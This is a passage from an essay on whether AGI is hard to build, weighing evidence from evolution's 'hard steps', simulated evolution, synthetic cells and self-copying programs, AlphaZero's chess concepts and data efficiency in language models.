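*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) rejects Carter's premise that nothing in particular delayed the evolution of humans. The planet was changing the whole time, largely because of life. The altitude of the highest permanent settlements suggests that people need at least 53% to 59% of the present oxygen level, and open fires need nearly 88%. The atmosphere reached such levels for good only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Eukaryotes and animals needed less oxygen, but the atmosphere had almost none for the first half of Earth's history.

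The coincidence that puzzled Carter is much weaker on this timescale. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and closes in a billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through it. If our evolution had required a single hard step within that window, we would on average have arrived halfway through. Our arrival time doesn't rule out such a step, but it is no longer evidence for one.

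Most candidate hard steps appear to have happened only once, which biologists often take as a sign that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues give other explanations. The same step may have happened in other lineages that died out without a trace. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organs by absorbing bacteria over a billion years ago. This looked like a unique event until biologists realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same within the last 140 million years. It has only three known species, and if it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known. The first group to make a breakthrough may also take all the available space or change the environment so that other groups can't follow. Humans may have done this to other intelligent apes, including the Neanderthals.

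Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have disproved it. The rise of oxygen could itself have been a lucky event on a planetary scale. Telescopes may eventually help test this, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare on Earth-like planets if either photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is a hard step.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of the oxygen explanation. In their model, two late transitions were impossible until the right conditions existed, and then both happened fairly quickly. This made fast rates more probable, but rates that would produce intelligence on fewer than one planet in 10^12 still had more than 60% of the probability. That figure mostly reflects the same starting assumption as before. Environmental delays remove Carter's evidence for hard steps, but they don't provide strong evidence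 against them.

Even if evolution had to pass through hard, improbable steps to produce intelligence, those steps may have little to do with AI, since a developer doesn't need photosynthesis or a cell nucleus. They would matter for AI if some of them were steps in the evolution of minds.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest two places to look: the genetic code and symbolic language. They argue that evolution gets stuck where a code and the machinery that reads it each depend on the other. Genes, for example, encode the very molecules that translate genes into proteins. If a code C specifies an interpreter f(C), and an organism with that interpreter passes on a code g(f(C)), then a working system needs

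C = g(f(C))

so the code and its interpreter have to become viable together. Prokopenko and colleagues present this as a conjecture and do not estimate how improbable either event was. If they are right, AI developers start with a large advantage. Computers already run code, and language models learn from a language that people have already invented. The remaining difficulty could then be much smaller than the difficulty evolution faced.

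### Crows, octopuses and the last step to humans

The selection effect guarantees that everything human intelligence requires evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of it also evolved in other lineages. Independent evolution of the same ability, called convergence, is therefore better evidence that the ability was easy to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large brains for their size, good memories, and the ability to use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and may be about as intelligent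 as great apes.

In a set of slides, Shulman gives three explanations for these cases. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once animals have nervous systems. There may instead be a hard step between a crow or chimpanzee and a human. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually good kind of nervous system that is easy to extend, and observers evolve only on planets where this happens.

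Eyes show how hard the last possibility is to exclude. They seem easy to evolve because they appeared in many lineages, but those lineages all inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and some of the same control genes. Nervous systems may have had a similar shared starting point. Some kinds of nervous system might also be dead ends that rarely advance much beyond the level of an insect. If a dead end usually evolves first and fills all the niches, most planets would never produce human-level intelligence, and we could not tell this from the timing of our own history.

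Two studies published in *Science* in 2025 examined how much of their brain circuitry birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor. Fernando García-Moreno's group compared developing brains in chicks, geckos and mice. In the pallium, the region that includes the mammalian cortex, neurons with similar roles in sensory circuits formed at different times and places in the embryo, so the group concluded that birds and mammals had evolved these circuits separately. Henrik Kaessmann's group found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, are very similar in birds and mammals, while many excitatory neurons have diverged. It seems that at least two circuit designs that support clever behaviour have evolved, though from partly shared components. This makes it less likely that the layout of the mammalian cortex was a rare accident. The studies don't show whether the origin of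 neurons was one, because neurons evolved much earlier.

Convergent evolution also has not produced the full range of human abilities in any other surviving lineage. No other lineage does science, for example, and chess programs show that a system can be very good at one task without being easy to extend to others. But if the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from reaching it, we should expect to see no equals even if the last step is easy.

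In the critique that described the genomic bottleneck, Zador infers from the evolutionary timeline that language and reasoning may be relatively easy to add to a solid foundation. He notes that vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago and the basic organisation of the mammalian cortex was in place about 100 million years ago, while modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. If AI reached the level of a mouse, he concludes, human intelligence might be only a small step away.

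Carter's model partly supports him. It implies that hard steps should be spread widely over Earth's history, so it is very unlikely that two or more occurred in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from the chimpanzees', though one could have. The speed of the change is not enough to show that it was easy, because even a rare accident can happen quickly after a long wait. The ordinary proportions of the human brain and the small genetic difference from apes are better reasons to think it was easy.

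Machines have not followed Zador's order of events. Language models learned to write essays and solve mathematical problems without first matching a mouse's ability to find its way around a field. They learned language from people, who had already taken the last step in that sequence. The order in which abilities evolved is therefore a doubtful guide to which ones will be hard for AI.

### Running evolution on a computer

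Another version of the argument does not depend on comparing evolution with engineers. If evolution can produce intelligence, someone with enough computing power could simulate evolution until it does so again. This version still requires premise 2 to be true, and the computing power must be affordable.

Shulman and Bostrom used the number of neurons in animals to estimate the computing power needed to simulate evolution. About 10^19 insects with up to 100,000 neurons each give 10^24 neurons, and other animals bring the total to about 10^25. Simulating these neurons over a billion years of evolution within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second by their estimate, depending on how detailed the neuron model is. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, since even their simplest models, at about one operation per neuron per second, would need 10^34. The fastest supercomputer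 at the time could perform 10^16 operations per second.

An engineer simulating evolution could use far less computation by selecting directly for intelligence. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as defences against parasites, and it often works against larger brains because they use more energy. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether selecting directly would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted that the reduction would be enough, so they placed more weight on the general comparison between evolution and human engineers.

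Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which for Cotra means AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system from several biological quantities, which she called anchors. Two of them come from evolution:

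| Anchor | Basis | Operations needed, with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since neurons first appeared | About 10^41 |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, which gets feedback about once per generation | About 10^33 |

The evolution anchor is close to the total from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, which is about 3 × 10^41 operations (10^34 per second for a year). The anchor is 100 billion times larger than the 10^30-operation training run that Benson-Tilsen doubted would be enough for AGI. Cotra intended the anchor as a cautious upper figure, but it covers only one planet. If one suitable planet in a million produces intelligence, the expected computation rises to 10^47 operations. The anchor also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world that the animals live in.

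The genome anchor converts the length of a recipe into an amount of work, much as Turing and Kurzweil did, but it measures that work in computation rather than labour. This approach has some support, since larger networks generally need more data to train. But nobody has shown that the same rule holds for something like a genome, which describes how to grow a learner.

Cotra gave each of these two anchors only about a tenth of the weight in her forecast, and most of the rest to anchors based on the size of the brain. Her median forecast was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it up to about 2040, partly because she now thought that less demanding kinds of training might be enough. Forecasters now rely more on direct measurements of what AI systems can do. The evolution anchor is useful mainly as an upper limit on the computation needed, and selection effects make even that limit uncertain.

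TsviBT broadly accepts that a big enough simulated evolution would eventually find AGI, but expects the first attempts to produce almost nothing. Life wouldn't get started, or the simulated creatures wouldn't develop much beyond what their designers had built in. The designers could simulate physics in more detail or try many different worlds, but both use more computing power. He expects many shortcuts to make the search stall by removing some dimension that mattered, so he distrusts the savings that Shulman and Bostrom hope for. For example, contests with parasites may have contributed nothing to intelligence, while contests with predators and rivals may have helped, and nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which contests can be left out.

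TsviBT's other doubt is about time, because each generation has to finish before the next can start. Extra computers can enlarge the population but can't run successive generations at the same time. A billion generations at one second each would take about 32 years, and every creature would have to grow up, learn and compete within its second. Clever designers could shorten the sequence, but he counts that as conceptual progress, which he thinks is the scarce input.

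A less ambitious search has already worked. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a machine to find a rule for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. People normally write such rules by hand. A separate neural network, the meta-network, received a game-playing program's recent actions, predictions and scores, and set the targets towards which the program adjusted itself. The researchers ran many of these programs on 57 Atari games and kept changing the meta-network in whatever direction made the programs learn to score higher.

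The resulting rule beat all hand-written rules on the Atari games. It also did better than several leading methods on other games it had not encountered during the search. The programs could make predictions that the researchers had given no meaning, and some of these came to anticipate important events such as large rewards. Nobody had to think of these predictions first, which counts against the idea that every improvement in learning requires a human insight.

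But the researchers had supplied a great deal. The programs were neural networks that learned by gradient descent and already estimated the value of each action by a standard method, and people had designed the games with clear scores. The search also used gradients, so the researchers could calculate from every trial which way to change the rule. Evolution had no such guide, and this difference is part of why Oh and colleagues avoided its long sequence of generations. This approach was possible because they searched for one component of a learning system, and people already understood the other components.

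The choice of games mattered too. When the team ran the same search on simple grid worlds, the rule it found did much worse on Atari. This is a small example of the problem TsviBT predicted, since the simpler environments evidently lacked something the search needed. It is also encouraging for his opponents, because richer environments fixed the problem without a new theory of learning. The same remedy would work for a strong mind only if developers can supply environments rich enough to reward the abilities they want, and if the kinds of program they search include some with those abilities.

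## The comparison with building a living thing from scratch

Benson-Tilsen compares making a mind with making a living thing. People understand the parts of living things much less well than the parts of Oh and colleagues' game-playing programs. He notes that the biologist Craig Venter made "a quasi-synthetic lifeform", and asks how long it would take, without copying DNA sequences from existing life, to make a minimal organism that could spread without limit on its own. He gives no estimate, but the question supports his argument only if it would take a long time.

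Bacteria show that such an organism is possible, and its specification is short. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs, or 1.15 megabytes, roughly the length Carmack expects for the first AGI program. If nobody can write a megabyte of DNA for a new bacterium, then writing a short specification may be far beyond us even when the thing it specifies can plainly exist. Whether the same is true of a mind depends on what makes a bacterium's DNA so hard to write.

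### Synthetic genomes in existing cells

In 2010 Venter's institute synthesised the chromosome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with a very small genome, and transplanted it into a cell of a related species. The resulting cell, JCVI-syn1.0, lived and reproduced. But the team had copied almost all of the sequence from nature, and the recipient cell supplied the membrane, the ribosomes (which build proteins) and everything else needed to read the new DNA.

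Researchers then tried to design a smaller genome, using what biologists knew about each gene to decide which ones a cell needs. According to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, this design did not produce a living cell. So they disrupted the genes of JCVI-syn1.0 at random to see which ones the cells could live without. Of 901 genes, 240 were essential, 432 were dispensable, and losing any of the other 229 slowed growth to some degree.

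Even this list was not enough. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports that a genome without any of the "non-essential" genes did not work either. Two genes may do the same job, in which case a cell can lose either one but not both.

The minimal cell that finally grew, JCVI-syn3.0, appeared in 2016 with 473 genes. Researchers could not then assign a specific function to 149 of them, and according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, 79 of those did not fit even a broad category. The cell took two to three hours to double, compared with one hour for JCVI-syn1.0, and often grew into irregular shapes. A healthier version, JCVI-syn3A, restores 19 of the deleted genes. Its genome of 543,000 base pairs comes to 136 kilobytes, which is not much larger than the shooting game *.kkrieger*.

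This history supports Benson-Tilsen's comparison. The researchers had the full text of a working genome and could synthesise any variant of it, yet they failed when they relied on their understanding of the genes. They succeeded by starting from a working genome and testing what they could remove. However, they did make a working minimal cell without knowing what nearly a third of its genes do. Trial and error made up for the missing knowledge, but only because evolution had supplied the genome they started from.

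An unexplained gene may be an improvised fix rather than a sign of a missing insight about life. Danchin and Fang (2016) argue in *Unknown unknowns* that evolution makes new functions out of whatever structures a cell already has, so genomes are full of such fixes, or kludges. Someone designing a cell from scratch might not need the same ones.

Biologists have also learned more since 2016, though it is hard to say how much. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* gives the share of proteins with unknown functions as about 15%, half of the original 31%. But the 79 genes without even a broad category were already only 17% of the total in 2016, so the 15% and 31% figures may use different standards. A computer model in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, 2026) is a better sign of progress. It simulates the whole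 100-minute life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, including metabolism, growth and division. Inventing a cell is harder than simulating an existing one, but it would require much of the same knowledge.

### Cells from non-living parts

Other researchers assemble cells from separate molecules instead of modifying living ones. On 1 July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues announced SpudCell, a bubble of fatty membrane containing DNA and proteins. It grows, copies its DNA and divides, and the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) presents it as the first of its kind. The results have not yet been peer reviewed, and Adamala says that SpudCell is not alive.

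SpudCell relies heavily on ready-made components. Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* reports that SpudCell's DNA and proteins come from various viruses and bacteria. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* reports that it also gets a commercial set of 36 enzymes for reading DNA and making proteins. Its small genome has no genes for processing food or making ribosomes, so the researchers deliver nutrients and *E. coli* ribosomes in smaller bubbles that fuse with the cell.

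Ribosomes may be the hardest part to replace. Each one has more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and nobody has yet made a working one from scratch. In bacteria, about a third of ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes.

The cells also falter after five divisions, by which time only about 30% have a complete genome, according to Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* The genome consists of seven separate circles of DNA, and a cell needs at least one copy of each. A small error rate is enough to cause this loss. If each circle independently had a 3.4% chance of being lost at each division, about 30% of cells would still have all seven after five divisions (0.966^35).

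The division mechanism is more encouraging. Natural cells divide with the help of a cytoskeleton, an internal scaffold of protein fibres, and for years nobody could reproduce this in a synthetic cell. Adamala read about a simpler method, in which proteins crowd together on the membrane and bend it until it splits, and she made it work. So a designer can sometimes do without a complicated natural part. But the cytoskeleton also helps natural cells organise their contents and share out their DNA, and SpudCell lacks a way to do either.

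SpudCell does not yet improve by itself. Cells with genes that made them grow larger had more offspring and became more common, but the researchers had introduced those genetic differences. The enzyme that copies the DNA is too accurate to produce useful mutations. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford who was not involved, told Scientific American that the field is "pretty far away" from a cell that fully replicates itself. As of 2026, SpudCell meets neither of Benson-Tilsen's conditions, because it uses copied sequences and can't survive on its own.

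### Programs that begin to copy themselves

The best evidence against the comparison comes from much simpler replicators, some of which appear without anyone designing them. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 random programs, each 64 bytes long. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result, and split it in two. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nothing rewarded them for doing so. In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds.

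The researchers had supplied a language that suits copying. Its only ten commands include two for copying a byte from one place to another and two for making a loop, so a self-copier needs little more than a loop that copies a byte and moves on to the next one. In another language, a single byte could copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds.

In a language called SUBLEQ, by contrast, no self-copier arose from random programs, even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ's only command subtracts one number from another and then may jump to a different place in the program. The language can express any computation, but the shortest self-copier the researchers managed to write took 60 bytes, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. When they put a self-copier in by hand, it often spread through the whole population.

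Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs interact and modify each other. Two years later, some of the same researchers withdrew much of this claim. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a self-copier before it spreads, and counted how many programs they had to test to find one.

| How the programs arose | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
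|---|---|
| Interaction, as in the original experiment | 5 million |
| Drawn completely at random | 29 million |
| Drawn at random, with about half the bytes being commands | 450,000 |
| The same, but also favouring a byte that helps line up the copy | 94,000 |

Interaction was therefore only about six times better than blind trial at finding self-copiers, and worse than blind trial with a better mixture of bytes. Self-copiers needed interaction to spread, but blind trial could find them without it.

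There are 2^512 possible programs of 64 bytes, but about one in 2^25 copies itself, because most of the bytes can have almost any value. If all 25 bytes of the shorter SUBLEQ program had to be exactly right, only one random sequence in 2^200 would work, and no search would find it. Someone who knew only that short self-copying programs exist in both languages could not have predicted which search would succeed.

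Copying is also easier in a computer than in a cell. A program doesn't have to copy the processor that reads it, and the processor never wears out. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts replicators that get this kind of help with the self-copying cellular automata of John von Neumann and Christopher Langton, where the rules are simple and general and the replicator contains the machinery that builds the copy. Benson-Tilsen's organism would have to contain such machinery and also make it out of ordinary chemicals.

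**Whether the programs keep improving.** Natural replicators evolved into whales and people, so the first self-copier matters less than what follows it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw one kind of self-copier replace another but left open how much complexity could arise. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) gave the programs a task to improve at. The researchers divided about 524,000 random 32-byte programs, written in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor, into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic. A program that calculated it correctly was certain to interact with another program in that round, while the others had a 30% chance.

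The first self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions and had no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later ones needed only a few bytes for copying because they used a single built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The remaining bytes could evolve to do the calculation. When the researchers removed that instruction and its close relatives, the programs evolved a loop that did the same job, but much more slowly.

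The programs solved harder problems only when the groups had some contact. When the groups were completely separate, the programs solved only first-degree polynomials, the simplest kind. When 5% of interactions were with partners drawn from the whole population, solutions to easy problems spread and became starting points for solving quadratic and cubic ones. Assigning the entire population to a single problem did not help, even with partial credit for nearly right answers.

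These replicators improve only up to a limit, which Cicala and colleagues attribute to the programs being 32 bytes long and having no way to cooperate. With more groups, some programs evolved to calculate sixth-degree polynomials. The researchers chose the problems and the contact between groups, and the Z80's engineers had provided the block-copy instruction. Programs with copying built in from the start also solved more of the hard problems than those that had to evolve it. The experiments therefore show that a self-copier can arise from noise and become useful, but they give little reason to expect it to keep improving without limit.

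### A short RNA that makes itself

RNA can store a sequence, as DNA does, and some RNA molecules can also speed up chemical reactions. Many biologists think life began with an RNA molecule that copied itself. Before 2026, the known RNA molecules that could copy other RNA were about 150 to 300 letters long, and none could make even one complete strand of its own sequence. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) report an RNA-copying molecule, QT45, with only 45 letters, or 90 bits.

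Gianni and colleagues started with roughly ten trillion random sequences and selected those that could copy RNA over 18 rounds. QT45's sequence did not come from any living thing, so it meets the condition about copying that SpudCell fails. They estimate that only about one random sequence in 10^16 would fold the way QT45 does, so a pool of that size would contain one about once in a thousand attempts. Yet the pool also yielded two unrelated molecules with the same ability, so they suspect that many different short RNAs can copy RNA.

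QT45 isn't yet a replicator. An RNA strand copies itself in two steps, first making a complementary strand and then using that strand as a template for a new copy of the original. QT45 can do both, but only in separate reactions, each with a yield of about 0.2% after 72 days. The researchers supplied ready-made blocks of three letters, and for the second step they also had to add a six-letter piece of QT45's own sequence.

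QT45's copying errors also hinder evolution. It gets about 94% of letters right when it makes the complementary strand, so only 11% of finished strands are perfect. In the team's model of a replicating population, working versions would make up less than 0.5% of the molecules at this accuracy. At 97.4%, which another RNA copier has achieved, they would make up about 12%. So far, the improvement has come from researchers selecting the best molecules, not from the molecules copying themselves and evolving.

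QT45 counts against part of Benson-Tilsen's comparison, because chemists found the core of a replicator by searching, without designing it or knowing in advance what it would look like. But copying 45 letters with supplied materials is far simpler than making a membrane, finding food and building the machinery of a cell.

### Virus genomes from a trained model

An intermediate case is a genome written by a machine that has learned from natural ones. King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, used two models trained on natural DNA, much as an LLM is trained on text, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on the natural phage ΦX174, whose genome has about 5,400 letters, or 1.35 kilobytes. Sixteen of the phages they tested were viable. When the preprint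 appeared in September 2025, Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* described the work as the first time AI had produced an entire genome.

Producing a working genome is difficult because even the simplest genomes are so tightly organised that a single mutation can ruin them. King and colleagues also found that one of the new phages has a shell protein from a distant branch of evolution. An engineer changing ΦX174 one letter at a time would have been very unlikely to arrive at this phage. The model could produce the sequences without anyone first working out why each would function.

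It is harder to say how much the model contributed to this success. On PREreview, a website for reviews of preprints, a reviewer of the paper admired the experiments but pointed out that they lacked explicit baselines. If simple methods for varying or recombining natural relatives of ΦX174 would have produced a similar share of working phages, the model added little.

By Benson-Tilsen's standard, this is copying, because most of the information in the new genomes was already in the training data and the template. In the notation for conditional complexity, K(new genome | natural genomes) is small even when no natural phage has the same sequence. A phage also uses its host's ribosomes, so its genome leaves out the part of a cell that is hardest to build. The result is still more than copying, because the model chose working combinations that nobody had specified. It is design in the same sense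 as breeding, which also starts with a large stock of working material and has a good method for varying it. AI developers have a similar stock in human writing, which was Tarleton's reply to the comparison.

### What makes the two cases different

A mind that runs on a computer does not have to build the computer. Most of the remaining work on SpudCell concerns the cell's equivalent of that hardware, such as ribosomes, a cytoskeleton and a system to clear away damaged proteins. An AI developer buys hardware from a chip manufacturer. The difficulty of making a cell from scratch therefore overstates the difficulty of making a mind, unless thinking involves equally intricate machinery of its own.

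Software is also much faster to test. One experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 180 billion instructions and produced a good self-copier in about a minute, while each half of QT45's cycle takes 72 days. Chemists can partly compensate by testing trillions of molecules at once, but that works only when a single molecule does the job they are selecting for, and no test tube holds trillions of different synthetic cells. AI loses some of its advantage when an idea helps only in large networks, because the biggest training runs take months and are extremely expensive.

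Unfinished work is also more useful in AI than in genome design. A language model that makes many mistakes can still answer questions and earn money, and developers can measure whether the next version is better. A nearly correct genome may produce no living cell, as happened with the first minimal design, and researchers then learn little about which part was wrong.

Much less effort has also gone into building a living thing from scratch than into building AI. Adamala planned SpudCell when she opened her laboratory in 2016, and she told Science News that her team had taken the technology as far as a single lab could. She and other researchers have now founded a nonprofit called Biotic to share methods and coordinate the work. The leading AI companies each have thousands of employees and spend far more. The free-spreading organism in Benson-Tilsen's question could be very dangerous, and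 nobody has a good reason to build it, so it doesn't exist partly because people haven't tried to make it.

More money might not have fixed the failed minimal genome, because the researchers could already synthesise any sequence they wanted but did not know which one to write. More funding would have paid for experiments to find out, though, and experiments eventually produced a working cell.

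## Whether training produces rich structure without understanding

Tarleton objected to the comparison with living things, arguing that AI developers don't start from scratch. They have training data, and training has already produced structure out of proportion to what the developers understood. Benson-Tilsen conceded that the data break the analogy but denied that they supply what is missing.

### Prices and casting machines

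Benson-Tilsen answered with a comparison he credits to Kabir Kumar. Suppose someone wants to know how a metal-casting machine works, but can see only how commodity prices change. Foundries affect those prices, so the prices may in theory contain enough information. But many other processes affect them too, and studying prices would be a very poor way to learn how to cast metal. Benson-Tilsen thinks human writing is related to human thinking in much the same way. He also doubts that brain scans would directly reveal the important ideas.

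Text is in some respects more informative than the comparison suggests, because a price is a single number, whereas proofs, worked examples and arguments record many of the steps by which people reached a conclusion. Developers also don't need to reconstruct how people think, since any system that produces equally good work will do. When they train models on problems with answers that a program can check, they rely more on testing the models' own answers than on working out how people reached theirs. Benson-Tilsen could reply that people write down only the steps they can put into words, and that these rarely include how they formed a new idea. Tarleton had guessed that this was a hidden premise of the argument.

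Benson-Tilsen also claimed, with some uncertainty, that learning from text goes only "a little ways away from the data". He immediately doubted this metaphor and tried another, in which such learning explores a poor region of the possible structures, partly because of the data and partly because of how the learning system works. Elsewhere he gave the example of a search engine, which can show a very good poem after a few keystrokes. An observer who didn't know a person had written the poem might think computers had started to understand poetry.

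Unlike search engines, language models write text that nobody has written before. One of Benson-Tilsen's critics pointed out that GPT-4 could reason better than he would have predicted if GPT-3 had merely memorised shallow patterns. This suggested to him that models trained on text learn some of the processes that produced it.

AlphaZero needs a different answer because it learned from its own games, not human ones. Benson-Tilsen accepts that its network must contain some structure, but he doubts there is much and considers it narrow. For example, he thinks the network wouldn't represent most of the interesting concepts in mathematics. He also accepts that a learning process with a short description can produce a great deal, since evolution did. So his disagreement with Tarleton is about how much current learning processes can produce.

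### How complex trained weights can be

Training is a computation. If someone runs the same code on the same data, with the same seed for its random choices, the result is the same set of weights. The algorithmic complexity of the weights therefore has an upper limit:

K(weights) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(seed) + a constant

In practice, large training runs use thousands of processors, and small differences in timing change how numbers get rounded. These differences add some random bits, which developers could avoid by running everything in a fixed order.

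Karpathy's *microgpt* has 4,192 weights, which take up about 34 kilobytes at Python's default precision. Its code is about 10 kilobytes, and the 1,000 names it trains on are about 7 kilobytes. Running the code on the names reproduces the weights, so on a computer that runs Python, K(weights) is at most about 17 kilobytes, half the size of the stored weights. AlphaZero had no outside data, so the limit for its weights is little more than the length of its code plus the rules of chess.

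Training can't add algorithmic information that wasn't already in its inputs, but this limit doesn't prove Benson-Tilsen right, because K ignores computing time. Perfect chess has a low K because a short program could play it, even though no computer could finish running that program. AlphaZero's weights contain almost nothing that the rules and the code don't already determine, yet training them turned a beginner into a player stronger than any human.

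Factoring is a simpler example. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, and a program of a few lines could find them by trying every possible divisor, but it would never finish in practice. The primes therefore have low complexity given the product, but until somebody finds them, nobody can use them to read the messages that the product was meant to protect. Training similarly uses computing time to turn structure that its inputs only imply into structure that a program can use quickly. Epiplexity is meant to measure this kind of structure.

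The claim that learning goes only a little beyond the data must therefore be about usable structure. The limit on K can't settle that claim, so testing it requires examining what networks have learned.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, often thousands long. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of these numbers that is high when the concept applies. They looked for sums that used few of the numbers and were higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rejected.

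The method was first tested on concepts that people already have names for. It often needed only about ten examples to find the sum for a particular kind of piece. Strengthening a strategic concept inside the network helped AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network was using the concept.

They then kept only the unnamed concepts that were both teachable and new. They counted a concept as teachable if a second network that didn't know it could learn it from examples, and as new if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. The novelty test removed 27% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. In the layer they searched, AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more independent patterns than human games did, although the positions in them were no more varied.

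Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them and its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
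| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The players seem to have tried 12 or 16 puzzles each time. If so, their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier puzzles in the second set. The players may also have got better at guessing which kind of move AlphaZero would choose.

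In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, so in one line White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. Provoking a pawn in this way and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues report that many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess.

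This is good evidence for Tarleton. AlphaZero learned without human games, and its designers didn't give it these ideas, yet it seems to have found some that the world's best players had missed after centuries of study. But the concepts are all about chess, as Benson-Tilsen would expect, and people had to design a special method to extract them. He has guessed that language models compress some subjects differently from people, and that researchers might extract a few new ideas from them. He thinks that would be far from a program that keeps forming concepts and using them to form more.

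### How much data learning takes

By common estimates, a child has heard or read no more than about 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much language.

One of Benson-Tilsen's tests is whether a system can match current models after training on a small fraction of the human data. He gave the fraction as 1/1,000 in some comments and 1/300 in another, where he explained that he had lowered his original figure to 300 because people kept asking for the least impressive thing that AI wouldn't do soon. He wouldn't be very surprised by a 20-fold reduction in data, since a lot of the training text is junk. The test is less demanding than it sounds, because a thousandth of 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion, more than a hundred times what a child hears.

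In BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In the first year, the best entries did better on the contest's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In the second, entries that used more computing power tended to do better, so computation can apparently make up for some missing text. But the tests mostly cover grammar and basic language comprehension. A model that does well on them can't write software or explain tax law, so these results don't meet Benson-Tilsen's condition.

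The comparison with children is flawed because a child also sees, touches things, gets answers to questions, and starts with the innate design that evolution provided. Some of the gap may therefore reflect these advantages rather than a better way of learning. An AI developer would still have to find these advantages or replace them.

Tarleton and Benson-Tilsen interpret the gap differently. Tarleton doesn't see why an inefficient learner couldn't do everything people do with a feasible amount of brute force. AlphaZero is evidence for his view, since it learns much less from each game than a person would but can play enough games to surpass every human player within hours.

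Benson-Tilsen thinks this misses his point. He suspects that the same algorithms let people learn from little data and form new ideas. If a system needs vast amounts of data, its successes are weak evidence that it has those algorithms. He isn't arguing that an inefficient system would need some large multiple of the data to do research. He thinks that at any given time, brute force extends AI's abilities only slightly, from short tasks with clear feedback towards longer ones with unclear feedback.

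This is only part of his case. If a system performed like GPT-4 after training on less than ten times what a well-read adult has read, he would be confused and somewhat more worried, but he wouldn't conclude that AGI was close. He also accepts that AGI could come from a generally inefficient learner, though he would expect it to be efficient in particular areas, such as inventing interesting mathematics with little mathematical data.

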